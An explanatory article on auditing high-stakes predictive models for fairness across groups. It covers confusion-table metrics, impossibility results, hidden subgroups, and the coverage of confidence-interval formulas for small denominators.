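# Auditing high-stakes predictive models for fairness: group error rates and confidence intervals

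## What a group audit measures

A group audit of a predictive model measures how often the model is wrong about the members of each group it scores, such as women and men, or Black and White defendants. The auditor takes a set of people whose outcomes are now known and compares the model's predictions with what happened, separately for each group, because an overall average can look good while a small group fares badly. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive AI in their electronic record systems, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Hospitals mostly use it to estimate risks such as an inpatient's risk of sepsis or an outpatient's risk of readmission. Courts use similar models to predict whether a defendant will offend again, and employers use them to screen applicants.

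### Scores, thresholds and stakes

The model outputs a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1 that a person has some outcome or will have it later. The score has no effect until somebody uses it to make a decision. Staff usually set a threshold and flag everyone who scores at or above it. When places are scarce, an agency may instead rank everyone by score and take the top 50 or 500. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) explain that this is common in public policy in *Aequitas*, their paper on an open-source audit toolkit.

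Choosing a threshold means weighing one kind of harm against another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to choose advanced over conservative surgery when that probability is at least 10%. A doctor who follows it accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range for the threshold at 5% to 40%, so the same scores can lead to quite different errors in different hospitals.

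The US government's working definition of a high-stakes use of AI appears in Kupor (2026), *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the director of the federal personnel office. A use is "high impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect such things as a person's civil rights, health, or access to work, housing or credit. Kupor writes that a use still counts as high-impact if officials approve the output without reviewing the underlying record themselves.

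### The four-cell table

A hypothetical model screens 1,000 patients for a disease and flags some of them for follow-up care. Later tests show that 100 of the 1,000 had the disease, a base rate of 10%.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
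| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classified correctly, here 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the disease whom the model flagged, which is 90 of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the disease whom the model missed, which is 20 of 100, or 20%. Many medical papers instead report sensitivity, which is one minus the FNR, or 80%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who had the disease, which is 80 of 170, or 47%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity depends on an outcome that nobody knows at the time of prediction. The PPV is the relevant figure for a patient who has just been told of a positive result.

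The selection rate is the share of people who receive the favourable decision, whatever their true outcome. Here the favourable decision is follow-up care, so the rate is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%. For a bail model it would be the share not flagged. Hiring auditors rely on this metric partly because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

A model that flagged nobody would classify 900 of these 1,000 patients correctly. Its accuracy would be 90%, higher than the invented model's 89%, but it would miss every sick patient. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns of the same problem in screening for rare conditions.

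The ADNEX results provide a real table to compare with the invented one. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, the 10% threshold produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives. The accuracy was therefore 79%, the FPR 36% and the FNR 5%. The accuracy is modest partly because the threshold is low, which leads to few missed cancers but many unnecessary operations.

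Two further metrics require the scores themselves, which aren't recorded in the four cells. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk should turn out to have the disease. There were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX's probabilities implied. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the ranking, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

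### Who bears each error

Saleiro and colleagues distinguish assistive interventions, which help the person flagged, from punitive ones, which harm them. For assistive interventions, they advise more concern with false negatives, because a missed patient goes untreated, whereas a wrongly flagged one may lose only an afternoon to a follow-up test. For punitive interventions, false positives matter more to the people scored, because a wrongly flagged defendant is jailed. If a defendant who wasn't flagged reoffends, the harm falls on someone else.

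The wording of the prediction can reverse this. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a model that predicts which low-income New Yorkers already have public health insurance, so that an agency can direct help to the rest. A false positive here is an uninsured person whom the agency assumes is insured and does not help. An auditor therefore has to work out how each error affects the person before choosing which error rate to compare. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes the same check in its seven questions about any new tool, one of which is what happens when the model is wrong and who is harmed.

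### Small denominators and sampling error

Suppose 240 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority group in which the disease is rarer, with a base rate of 5%. The group's FNR is calculated from only the 12 members who have the disease, so one more missed case raises it by more than eight percentage points. The other 228 members contribute to the FPR but not to the FNR. To get 100 cases from this group, the auditor would need records on about 2,000 of its members.

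When the denominator is small, the measured FNR can differ greatly from the model's true rate by chance. If a computer drew 12 sick patients at random from a huge population in which the model misses exactly 20%, and repeated the draw 1,000 times, about 69 draws would contain no missed patients. An auditor who saw only one of those draws would report a perfect record. About 205 draws would contain four or more missed patients, for an apparent FNR of a third or higher. This variation between draws of the same size, with the same model, is called sampling error. It shrinks as the denominator grows. With 120 sick patients per draw, fewer than one draw in 1,000 would show an FNR as high as a third.

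Sampling error also affects measured gaps between groups. Zaccour and colleagues repeatedly sampled records of people on parole in Georgia. The model they used labelled Black parolees as future reoffenders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than White parolees. More than 10% of their samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of their samples of 500, instead showed a disadvantage for White parolees. Those shares probably overstate the effect of sampling error alone, because the simulation also re-split the data between training and auditing 100 times and bootstrapped each sample, recomputing the gap on many sets redrawn from the same records.

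### What a 95% interval means

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much sampling error could have moved it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who defined it by how the procedure performs over repeated use. If auditors repeatedly compute 95% intervals in valid applications, 95% of those intervals will, on average, contain the true value. That share is the procedure's coverage. In the computer exercise above, a procedure with exactly 95% coverage would produce about 950 intervals out of 1,000 that contain the true FNR of 20%.

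Suppose the model flagged 9 of the group's 12 sick patients and 23 of its 228 healthy ones. Wilson's formula, one of the standard ones, gives a confidence interval for each of these two rates. Simulation studies test how closely the actual coverage of such intervals matches the stated level in small groups.

| Metric | Estimate for the group of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 214 of 240 = 89% | 85% to 92% |
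| Selection rate | 32 of 240 = 13% | 10% to 18% |
| FPR | 23 of 228 = 10% | 7% to 15% |
| PPV | 9 of 32 = 28% | 16% to 45% |
| FNR | 3 of 12 = 25% | 9% to 53% |

All five rows come from the same patients, yet the FNR is several times less certain than the accuracy. The data are compatible with a model that misses half the sick people in this group, and also with one that misses far fewer than the 20% missed in the whole population. The 25% estimate alone does not show this uncertainty. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) calls intervals fundamental to interpretation because groups usually differ in size and are often small.

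The 95% in the last row describes how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true FNR over many repetitions. Greenland and colleagues reject reading it as a 95% chance that the true FNR lies between 9% and 53%, because once the auditor has computed an interval, the true rate is either inside it or outside. A Bayesian interval can be read that way, but it requires a further assumption about which rates were plausible before the data came in. A 95% interval also doesn't have a 95% chance of containing the next audit's estimate. Even for two ideal studies of equal precision, the chance that the first study's interval contains the second's estimate is 83%. *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?* cites a survey of psychology researchers and students in which 93% misread at least one statement about confidence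 intervals.

Coverage also depends on assumptions, including random sampling and honest selection of what to report. The sample is no longer random if a hospital loses track of its sickest patients, and the selection is not honest if an auditor publishes only the most striking groups. The interval also does not account for faulty outcome records. For their parole case, Zaccour and colleagues featured a metric that does not use recorded outcomes, reasoning that police re-arrests reflect a history of racial bias.

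### Who audits, and what they can see

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. By independence they mean separation from the team that built the system, so a company's own staff can qualify if they work apart from its engineers. They call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation under audit, and external if it has none. Internal and external auditors differ mostly in their access to data. To compute a group's FNR, an auditor needs each person's group, predicted outcome and true outcome, or needs someone who holds all three to do the counting.

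Developers hold the scores and can rerun the model at any threshold, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that organisations rarely share internal audit results and that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible. Hired consultancies get inside access under terms the client sets. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned its own audit from the consultancy ORCAA and, Birhane and colleagues note, defined the audit's scope.

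Hospitals can often check a model's predictions because they see what happens to their patients afterwards. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how UC Davis Health combined health records with insurance claims to compare predicted and actual unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits over the following year, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. But only 44% of 2,425 US hospitals with predictive models assess them for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*.

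Outside auditors work with whatever data they can obtain, and Zaccour and colleagues collect several cases. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain individual scores and outcomes for COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Two academic researchers needed court orders to get similar records on a US immigration detention tool. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, investigating a childcare-benefit fraud model in 2021, had only the four-cell tables for each gender, but its comparison still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Such tables are enough to calculate every rate and interval worked out above, but not calibration or AUROC. They also can't be used to assess an intersectional group, such as women over 80, unless the agency has counted that group separately. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net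 had no labelled records and could not query the benefit-fraud model it was studying, so it rebuilt the model and tested it on made-up profiles of typical claimants.

Auditors also argue over access to a model's internal workings, which companies guard as trade secrets. For group comparisons, this access seems to matter less than the amount of data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had a neural network estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions using 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating network was reasonably large, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. But this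 gap doesn't involve true outcomes. To measure false negative rates, an auditor must also find out which people had the disease or committed the offence, which querying the model cannot reveal.

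## Mathematical results on how averages hide group errors

### The overall error rate as a weighted average

A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in the separate groups, weighted by each group's share of the data. If group 1 makes up a share w₁ of the people tested and the model misclassifies a fraction e₁ of them, the group contributes w₁ × e₁ to the overall rate e. Adding up the contributions of all k groups gives

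e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

None of these terms can be negative, so none can exceed e. A group with share w therefore has an error rate of at most e/w. Since an error rate also cannot exceed 100%, the bound is min(1, e/w). The table shows the highest possible error rate for groups of different sizes.

| Overall accuracy | Group is 50% of the data | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
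| 95% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

At 95% accuracy, a model could misclassify every member of a group that is 5% of the data.

A group that an auditor names in advance will rarely come near this worst case, but some set of people always reaches it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, for any model that gives each person one fixed answer, the error rate among the worst-off share w of a dataset is exactly min(1, e/w), where e is the overall error rate. At 90% accuracy, the worst-off 10% are the people the model got wrong. They may have nothing else in common, so the practical question is how closely the errors follow characteristics that people share.

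In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) estimate the error in the worst-off group without naming the groups first. They fit a second model that predicts the first model's error from attributes such as age and race. Then they average the predicted errors over the worst-off 5% or 20% of people and correct for errors in the second model. In one test, they used four common methods to predict the best dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. The average squared error in the worst-off 5% was up to six times the overall average. The e/w bound, which also holds for squared errors, allows up to twenty times. Li and colleagues call their choice of attributes in this test extra conservative because they let every available input define a group.

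Worst-share estimates can also distinguish models with similar average accuracy. Four classifiers of satellite images had accuracies of 59% to 61%, and the worst-share estimate ranked one of them highest. On later images from Africa, where all four were least accurate, that classifier was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%.

### The same average for missed cases

Overall sensitivity and FNR are also weighted averages of the group rates, but each group's weight is its share of the people who have the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The model detects 828 of those in A, or 92%, and 60 of those in B, or 60%. Its overall sensitivity is 888 out of 1,000, or 88.8%, only 3.2 percentage points below its sensitivity in group A. Overall sensitivity would also be 88.8% if the model detected 888 of the 900 people in group A and nobody in group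 B.

A low base rate further reduces a group's weight in the overall FNR. The minority group in the earlier screening example made up 24% of the patients but only 12 of the 100 sick patients. With an overall error rate of 11%, the group's error rate could be as high as 46%. Its FNR could be as high as 100%, because the model missed 20 sick patients overall, and these could have included all 12 in the group.

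Breaking accuracy down by group doesn't fully solve the problem, because equal accuracy can conceal opposite errors. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, each with 200 sick members:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people missed | 80 of 200 (FNR 40%) | 20 of 200 (FNR 10%) |
| Healthy people flagged | 20 of 800 (FPR 2.5%) | 80 of 800 (FPR 10%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Sick people in group A are four times as likely to go untreated. Matos and colleagues advise against using accuracy gaps as a fairness metric, partly because accuracy gives every error the same weight.

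### Ranking within groups and across them

The AUROC behaves differently because it compares pairs of people, who can come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that the pooled AUROC is a weighted average over every pairing of groups. The weights depend on how the people with the outcome, and those without it, divide among the groups. Pairs from different groups can raise the pooled AUROC above the AUROC of every single group.

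Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 20% and 50%, and a score that records only group membership. Everyone in the first group gets 0.2 and everyone in the second gets 0.5. Within either group all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Across the whole population, 700 people have the outcome and 1,300 don't, which makes 910,000 pairs:

- In 410,000 pairs both people come from the same group. These are ties, and each counts as half.
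- In 400,000 pairs the person with the outcome is in the higher-risk group, so the score ranks the pair correctly.
- In the other 100,000 pairs the person with the outcome is in the lower-risk group, and the ranking is wrong.

The pooled AUROC is (400,000 + 205,000) / 910,000, or about 0.66. The score is also perfectly calibrated in both groups, although it does not distinguish sick members from healthy ones within either group.

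Reporting the AUROC by group exposes this, but it doesn't compare people in one group with people in another. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study to predict a coronary outcome within ten years. The AUROC was 0.768 for both women and men. Yet men who had the outcome ranked above women who didn't in about 80% of pairs, while women who had it ranked above men who didn't in only 74%. If a clinic allocated places by rank, this difference would disadvantage women. Some asymmetry is expected when base rates differ, because scores tend to be higher in the higher-risk group. Matos and colleagues consider the cross-group AUROC not yet validated enough for clinical use. They recommend comparing ordinary AUROCs by group, together with a measure of calibration.

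### Failing groups that nobody recorded

An auditor can only break results down by categories that someone has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases which may affect a model's performance. In one of its examples, a model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays had an overall AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

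Four in five of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients already under treatment. The model performed worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. In the same paper, a hip-fracture model had a sensitivity of 98% overall and 90% on subtle fractures. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% Wilson interval for their sensitivity runs from about 76% to 96%.

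Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. First, experts can label finer categories in advance, as they did for the fractures, but they will miss any category they don't think of. Second, experts can review the model's mistakes for patterns, which is how the drains were found, but they can easily overlook a rare pattern. Third, an algorithm can group similar cases into clusters, whose error rates are then compared. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, however, the clusters barely separated the known subtypes.

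Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) have since tested clustering on a much larger scale in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used 223,228 chest X-rays to train and test a model that detects an enlarged heart. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across 17 recorded categories, including sex, race, age band and type of image, and from 10% to 98% across 15 clusters found by an algorithm.

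The top of that range is partly an artefact of the clustering, which used the model's own predictions. The cluster with 98% sensitivity consists largely of images that the model scored as positive, and the model cleared only 2% of the healthy patients in it. But this does not explain the low end of the range. Sensitivity still ran from 10% to 50% after excluding the four clusters that Bissoto and colleagues describe by their unusually high or low scores. The cluster with 10% sensitivity consists mostly of male patients with a high body mass index, and its interval runs from 0% to 20%.

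A cluster is harder to act on than a recorded category, because somebody has to work out what its members share. The clusters were most strongly associated with how the image was taken, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, and much less with demographics. Several had no clear explanation. Two clusters that both featured support devices, such as tubes, differed in sensitivity by 24 percentage points, and the records didn't show why. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the related point that the clinically important failures in medical imaging often don't correspond to the information most easily available to developers.

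### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Once an auditor has each group's rates, it is tempting to ask for all of them to match. When base rates differ, this is usually impossible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that ties the rates together, and it follows from the four-cell table. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome, and the model flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These are the true positives, and for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

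FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless the PPV is perfect or the model detects nobody. Suppose a model predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 defendants each, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
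| Flagged and reoffend (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total (PPV 0.6) | 583 | 350 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 47% | 20% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged defendants go on to reoffend. But a defendant who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Chouldechova worked this out in response to the dispute over COMPAS, where each side relied on a different one of these two rates.

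Chouldechova shows how a difference in FPR leads to a difference in penalties, using a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between the groups is the gap in FPR times the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were 18 months and 6 months, non-reoffenders in the first group would serve 3.2 months more on average than those in the second.

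*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores rather than flags. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also have the same average score in both groups.

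If two groups have the same average score s₁ among people with the outcome and the same average score s₀ among people without it, calibration restricts their base rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, or p(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)s₀. Only one value of p satisfies this equation, so both groups must have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0).

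Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds. This is true of any method of assigning scores, so replacing the model with a judge or a doctor would not avoid the problem.

### What unequal performance shows

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection to group comparisons in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, and that unequal performance need not show unfairness. They study ideal models, whose scores equal the true probability of the outcome given the inputs, so any performance gap between groups cannot come from poor training or too little data.

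They use causal diagrams to describe how groups can differ. In the simplest cases only one thing varies:

- the spread of the inputs, with the same link from inputs to outcome (covariate shift);
- the link from inputs to outcome, because of some unmeasured factor (outcome shift);
- the base rate, with the disease producing the same signs in everyone (label shift);
- the signs that the disease produces, with the same base rate (presentation shift).

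An ideal model doesn't guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these cases or in combinations of them. Equal false positive and false negative rates are guaranteed only under label shift, and only if the model doesn't use group membership as an input. An ideal model that does use group membership will still be calibrated in every group.

An invented example of covariate shift shows how this happens. Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on blood pressure, in the same way for everyone, and the score is each person's true risk. In group A, 80% of people have a risk of either 5% or 95%, in equal numbers, and the other 20% have a risk of either 40% or 60%, also in equal numbers. In group B the proportions are reversed, so most people have a risk close to 50%. Both groups have a base rate of 50%. With a threshold of 50%, the FPR and FNR are both 12% in group A and 33% in group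 B. No other rule based on blood pressure would make fewer total errors in either group.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a check for this kind of explanation. The auditor reweights the whole population so that a control variable, here blood pressure, has the same distribution as in the group under study. If the reweighted population has the same error rate as the group, the control variable accounts for the gap. They applied the check to US census survey data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in inputs explained more of the performance gaps in predicting income above $50,000 than in predicting public health insurance.

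They acknowledge that the check has a serious weakness. Under covariate shift, a badly fitted model that ignores group membership will pass it as easily as an ideal one. The check therefore can't distinguish a gap caused by neglecting a small group from a gap that any model would have. If two groups' inputs barely overlap, the inputs will appear to explain any gap.

Equal results across groups can also mislead. If a hospital tests members of one group only when they are already very ill, its records for that group will contain mostly obvious cases. The model may then look as good for that group as for others while missing the milder cases that nobody tested. Pfohl and colleagues find that when selection into the data depends on the outcome as well as on the inputs or the group, a model that is well calibrated on the records need not be well calibrated in the wider population. Flawed outcome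 labels cause similar problems, and an auditor cannot detect either problem from the error rates alone.

I think the objection shows that a gap doesn't prove discrimination, but it is a much weaker argument for going back to averages. Healthy people in group B of the blood pressure example still face a 33% chance of a false alarm, whatever the cause, and their doctors need to know that. The ideal model is also ideal only for the inputs it has, so a large unavoidable gap may be a reason to look for a better test for group B. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using their controlled comparisons alongside ordinary group results. The audit tool *KAISEN* (2026) handles the incompatible criteria in a similar way. It measures all of them and reports the trade-offs, and the institution using the model decides which violations are unacceptable.

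### Minimum performance instead of parity

That institution still needs a standard to decide by. Matos and colleagues favour minimum acceptable performance for every group over parity regardless of the consequences. One reason is that AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have quite different clinical implications from 0.70 and 0.60, even though the gap is the same. Another is that a developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group, which critics call levelling down. In the earlier sensitivity example, lowering group A's sensitivity from 92% to 60% would produce perfect parity, but the model would miss another 288 sick people in group A without finding anyone new in group B. In the Oxford Internet Institute's bail example, relabelling some low-risk defendants as high-risk narrows the gap but does nothing for the disadvantaged group. If the standard were instead a minimum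 sensitivity of, say, 85%, the model would fail because of group B, and nobody would have a reason to make it worse for group A.

Setting the minimum is difficult because, as *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out, the best achievable value of a metric can differ between groups. In the blood pressure example, the developer could not meet a maximum error rate of 20% for group B without finding better inputs.

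One way to address this is to ask whether the model does more good than harm in each group. Matos and colleagues recommend measuring this with subgroup net benefit when there is a clear clinical rationale, though they want the metric tested further. It adds one point for each true positive and subtracts a penalty for each false positive, equal to the odds at the decision threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty is one ninth of a point. For the screening example's minority group, with 9 true positives and 23 false positives, the result is 9 − 23/9, or about 6.4 per 240 patients. Flagging nobody would give 0, and flagging everyone would give 12 − 228/9, or about −13.3. By this measure the model is worth using for the group, although the estimate is rough because the group has only 12 sick patients.

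When a model performs below the minimum for a group, fixing it may take more than a different training method. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* tested several methods for helping the worst-off group, and none consistently beat ordinary training on all the data. Extra information sometimes helps, as in a diabetes model that Matos and colleagues describe. The model was built on data from 477,558 UK patients, and adding ethnicity as an input improved its net benefit for Asian and Black patients.

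## Simulation studies of intervals for one small group

A minimum standard for every group is useful only if the auditor can measure error rates precisely enough to tell which groups meet it. In the screening example, the model missed 3 of the minority group's 12 sick patients, and Wilson's formula gave an interval of 9% to 53%. Other formulas give different limits for the same 12 patients. Statisticians compare the formulas by simulating thousands of samples with a known error rate and measuring each formula's coverage.

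### Five formulas for a single rate

Suppose n people have the outcome and the model misses x of them, so the measured rate is p̂ = x/n. The usual formulas assume that the people are an independent random sample and that the model misses each of them with the same probability p. For a 95% interval they use z = 1.96, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give the classical account. They start with the Wald interval, the one in most textbooks:

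p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far p̂ typically falls from p. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75/12) = 0.125, so the interval is 0.25 ± 0.245, or 0.5% to 49.5%. The formula treats p̂ as normally distributed and computes the standard error as if p̂ were the true rate. Both approximations are poor with 12 patients.

Wilson's interval drops the second approximation. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error comes from p itself: √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

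(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

Since z² is 3.84, the centre is (3 + 1.92)/(12 + 3.84), or 31.1%. The half-width is 22.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.9% to 53.2%. The centre is above the observed 25% because the formula in effect adds about four people to the sample and counts half of them as missed. This shift toward 50% gets smaller as n grows.

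The Agresti–Coull interval is a simpler relative. It puts Wilson's centre, p̃, and the enlarged sample size, ñ = n + z², into Wald's formula:

p̃ ± z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

The resulting interval is 8.3% to 53.9%. Adding two missed and two detected patients and then computing the Wald interval gives nearly the same answer and can be done by hand.

Clopper and Pearson's method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. The lower limit, 5.5%, is the true miss rate at which 3 or more misses would occur in only 2.5% of samples. The upper limit, 57.2%, is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur in 2.5% of samples. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but its intervals are wider.

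The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution for the rate that carries little information, Beta(½, ½). Updating this prior with the data gives Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution, here 7.6% to 52.9%. Brown and colleagues recommend it because it also has good coverage over repeated samples.

| Interval | 3 missed of 12 | 0 missed of 12 |
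|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.5% to 49.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 8.9% to 53.2% | 0% to 24.2% |
| Agresti–Coull | 8.3% to 53.9% | 0% to 28.2% (cut off at 0) |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.5% to 57.2% | 0% to 26.5% |
| Jeffreys | 7.6% to 52.9% | 0% to 18.5% |

### When the model missed nobody

When the model misses none of the 12 patients, the Wald standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 12 patients are too few to show that the model never misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among 12 patients is (1 − p)¹². The two-sided Clopper–Pearson method sets this equal to 2.5%, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/12), or about 26%.

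The "rule of three" puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 25% for 12 patients. It sets the chance of no misses to 5% instead, which gives a one-sided limit. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n. The exact one-sided limit for 12 patients is 22%, so the rule's limit is slightly too high. With 100 patients, both limits round to 3%.

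When a sample contains no misses, the Jeffreys upper limit of 18.5% is too low. In the earlier simulation, where the true FNR was 20%, about 7% of samples contained no misses, and the Jeffreys interval would exclude the true rate in all of them. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing that limit with the exact one.

Denominators this small occur in published work. The test set in *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* had 50 patients, 12 of them with malignant tumours. Detecting 11 of the 12 gives a sensitivity of 91.7%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 61.5% to 99.8%.

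### Where Wald and the bootstraps fall short

With 12 patients there are only 13 possible results, so an auditor can calculate coverage exactly. If the true FNR is 5%, then 54% of samples contain no misses, and the Wald interval from those samples never includes the true rate. Wald's coverage is therefore 46%, while Wilson's is 98%. At a true FNR of 20%, Wald's coverage is 91% and Wilson's is 98%.

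A larger sample doesn't always improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 people but 91.9% with 40. For a true rate of 0.5%, it drops from 94.5% with 591 people to 79.2% with 592. Coverage can change this suddenly because the number of misses must be a whole number, so the set of results whose intervals contain the true rate changes in jumps. A common textbook rule is to use the Wald interval only when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, but worst-case coverage under that rule is at most 87.5%, even in very large samples.

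Wilson's interval can also have low coverage when the true rate is very near 0 or 1. With 12 patients and a true FNR of 1.47%, a single miss puts the lower limit just above the true rate, and coverage falls to 84%. Brown and colleagues still recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. Above 40, they find Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull very similar and prefer Agresti–Coull because it is simpler. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on coverage of at least 95%.

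A recent simulation by Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, covers the conditions that matter most for a small group. It tests models that classify texts, with denominators from 10 to 250 and true rates from 50% to 95%. The same results apply to sensitivity, and to the FNR by subtraction. At a true sensitivity of 95%, the two most common methods did very badly:

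| People with the outcome | Wald coverage | Percentile bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 38% |
| 20 | 66% | 66% |

The percentile bootstrap recomputes the rate on thousands of samples redrawn from the data with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the original sample has no misses, no redrawn sample can have any, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. A refinement called BCa adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. Anglin found that BCa's coverage still fell short with fewer than 50 cases at a true rate of 90%, and with fewer than 75 at 95%.

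The Agresti–Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5% in these simulations. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%; with 12 cases, it would be 98%. Anglin also corrected the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling, which kept coverage at or above 95%. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage sometimes fell to 25% in small samples with high true rates.

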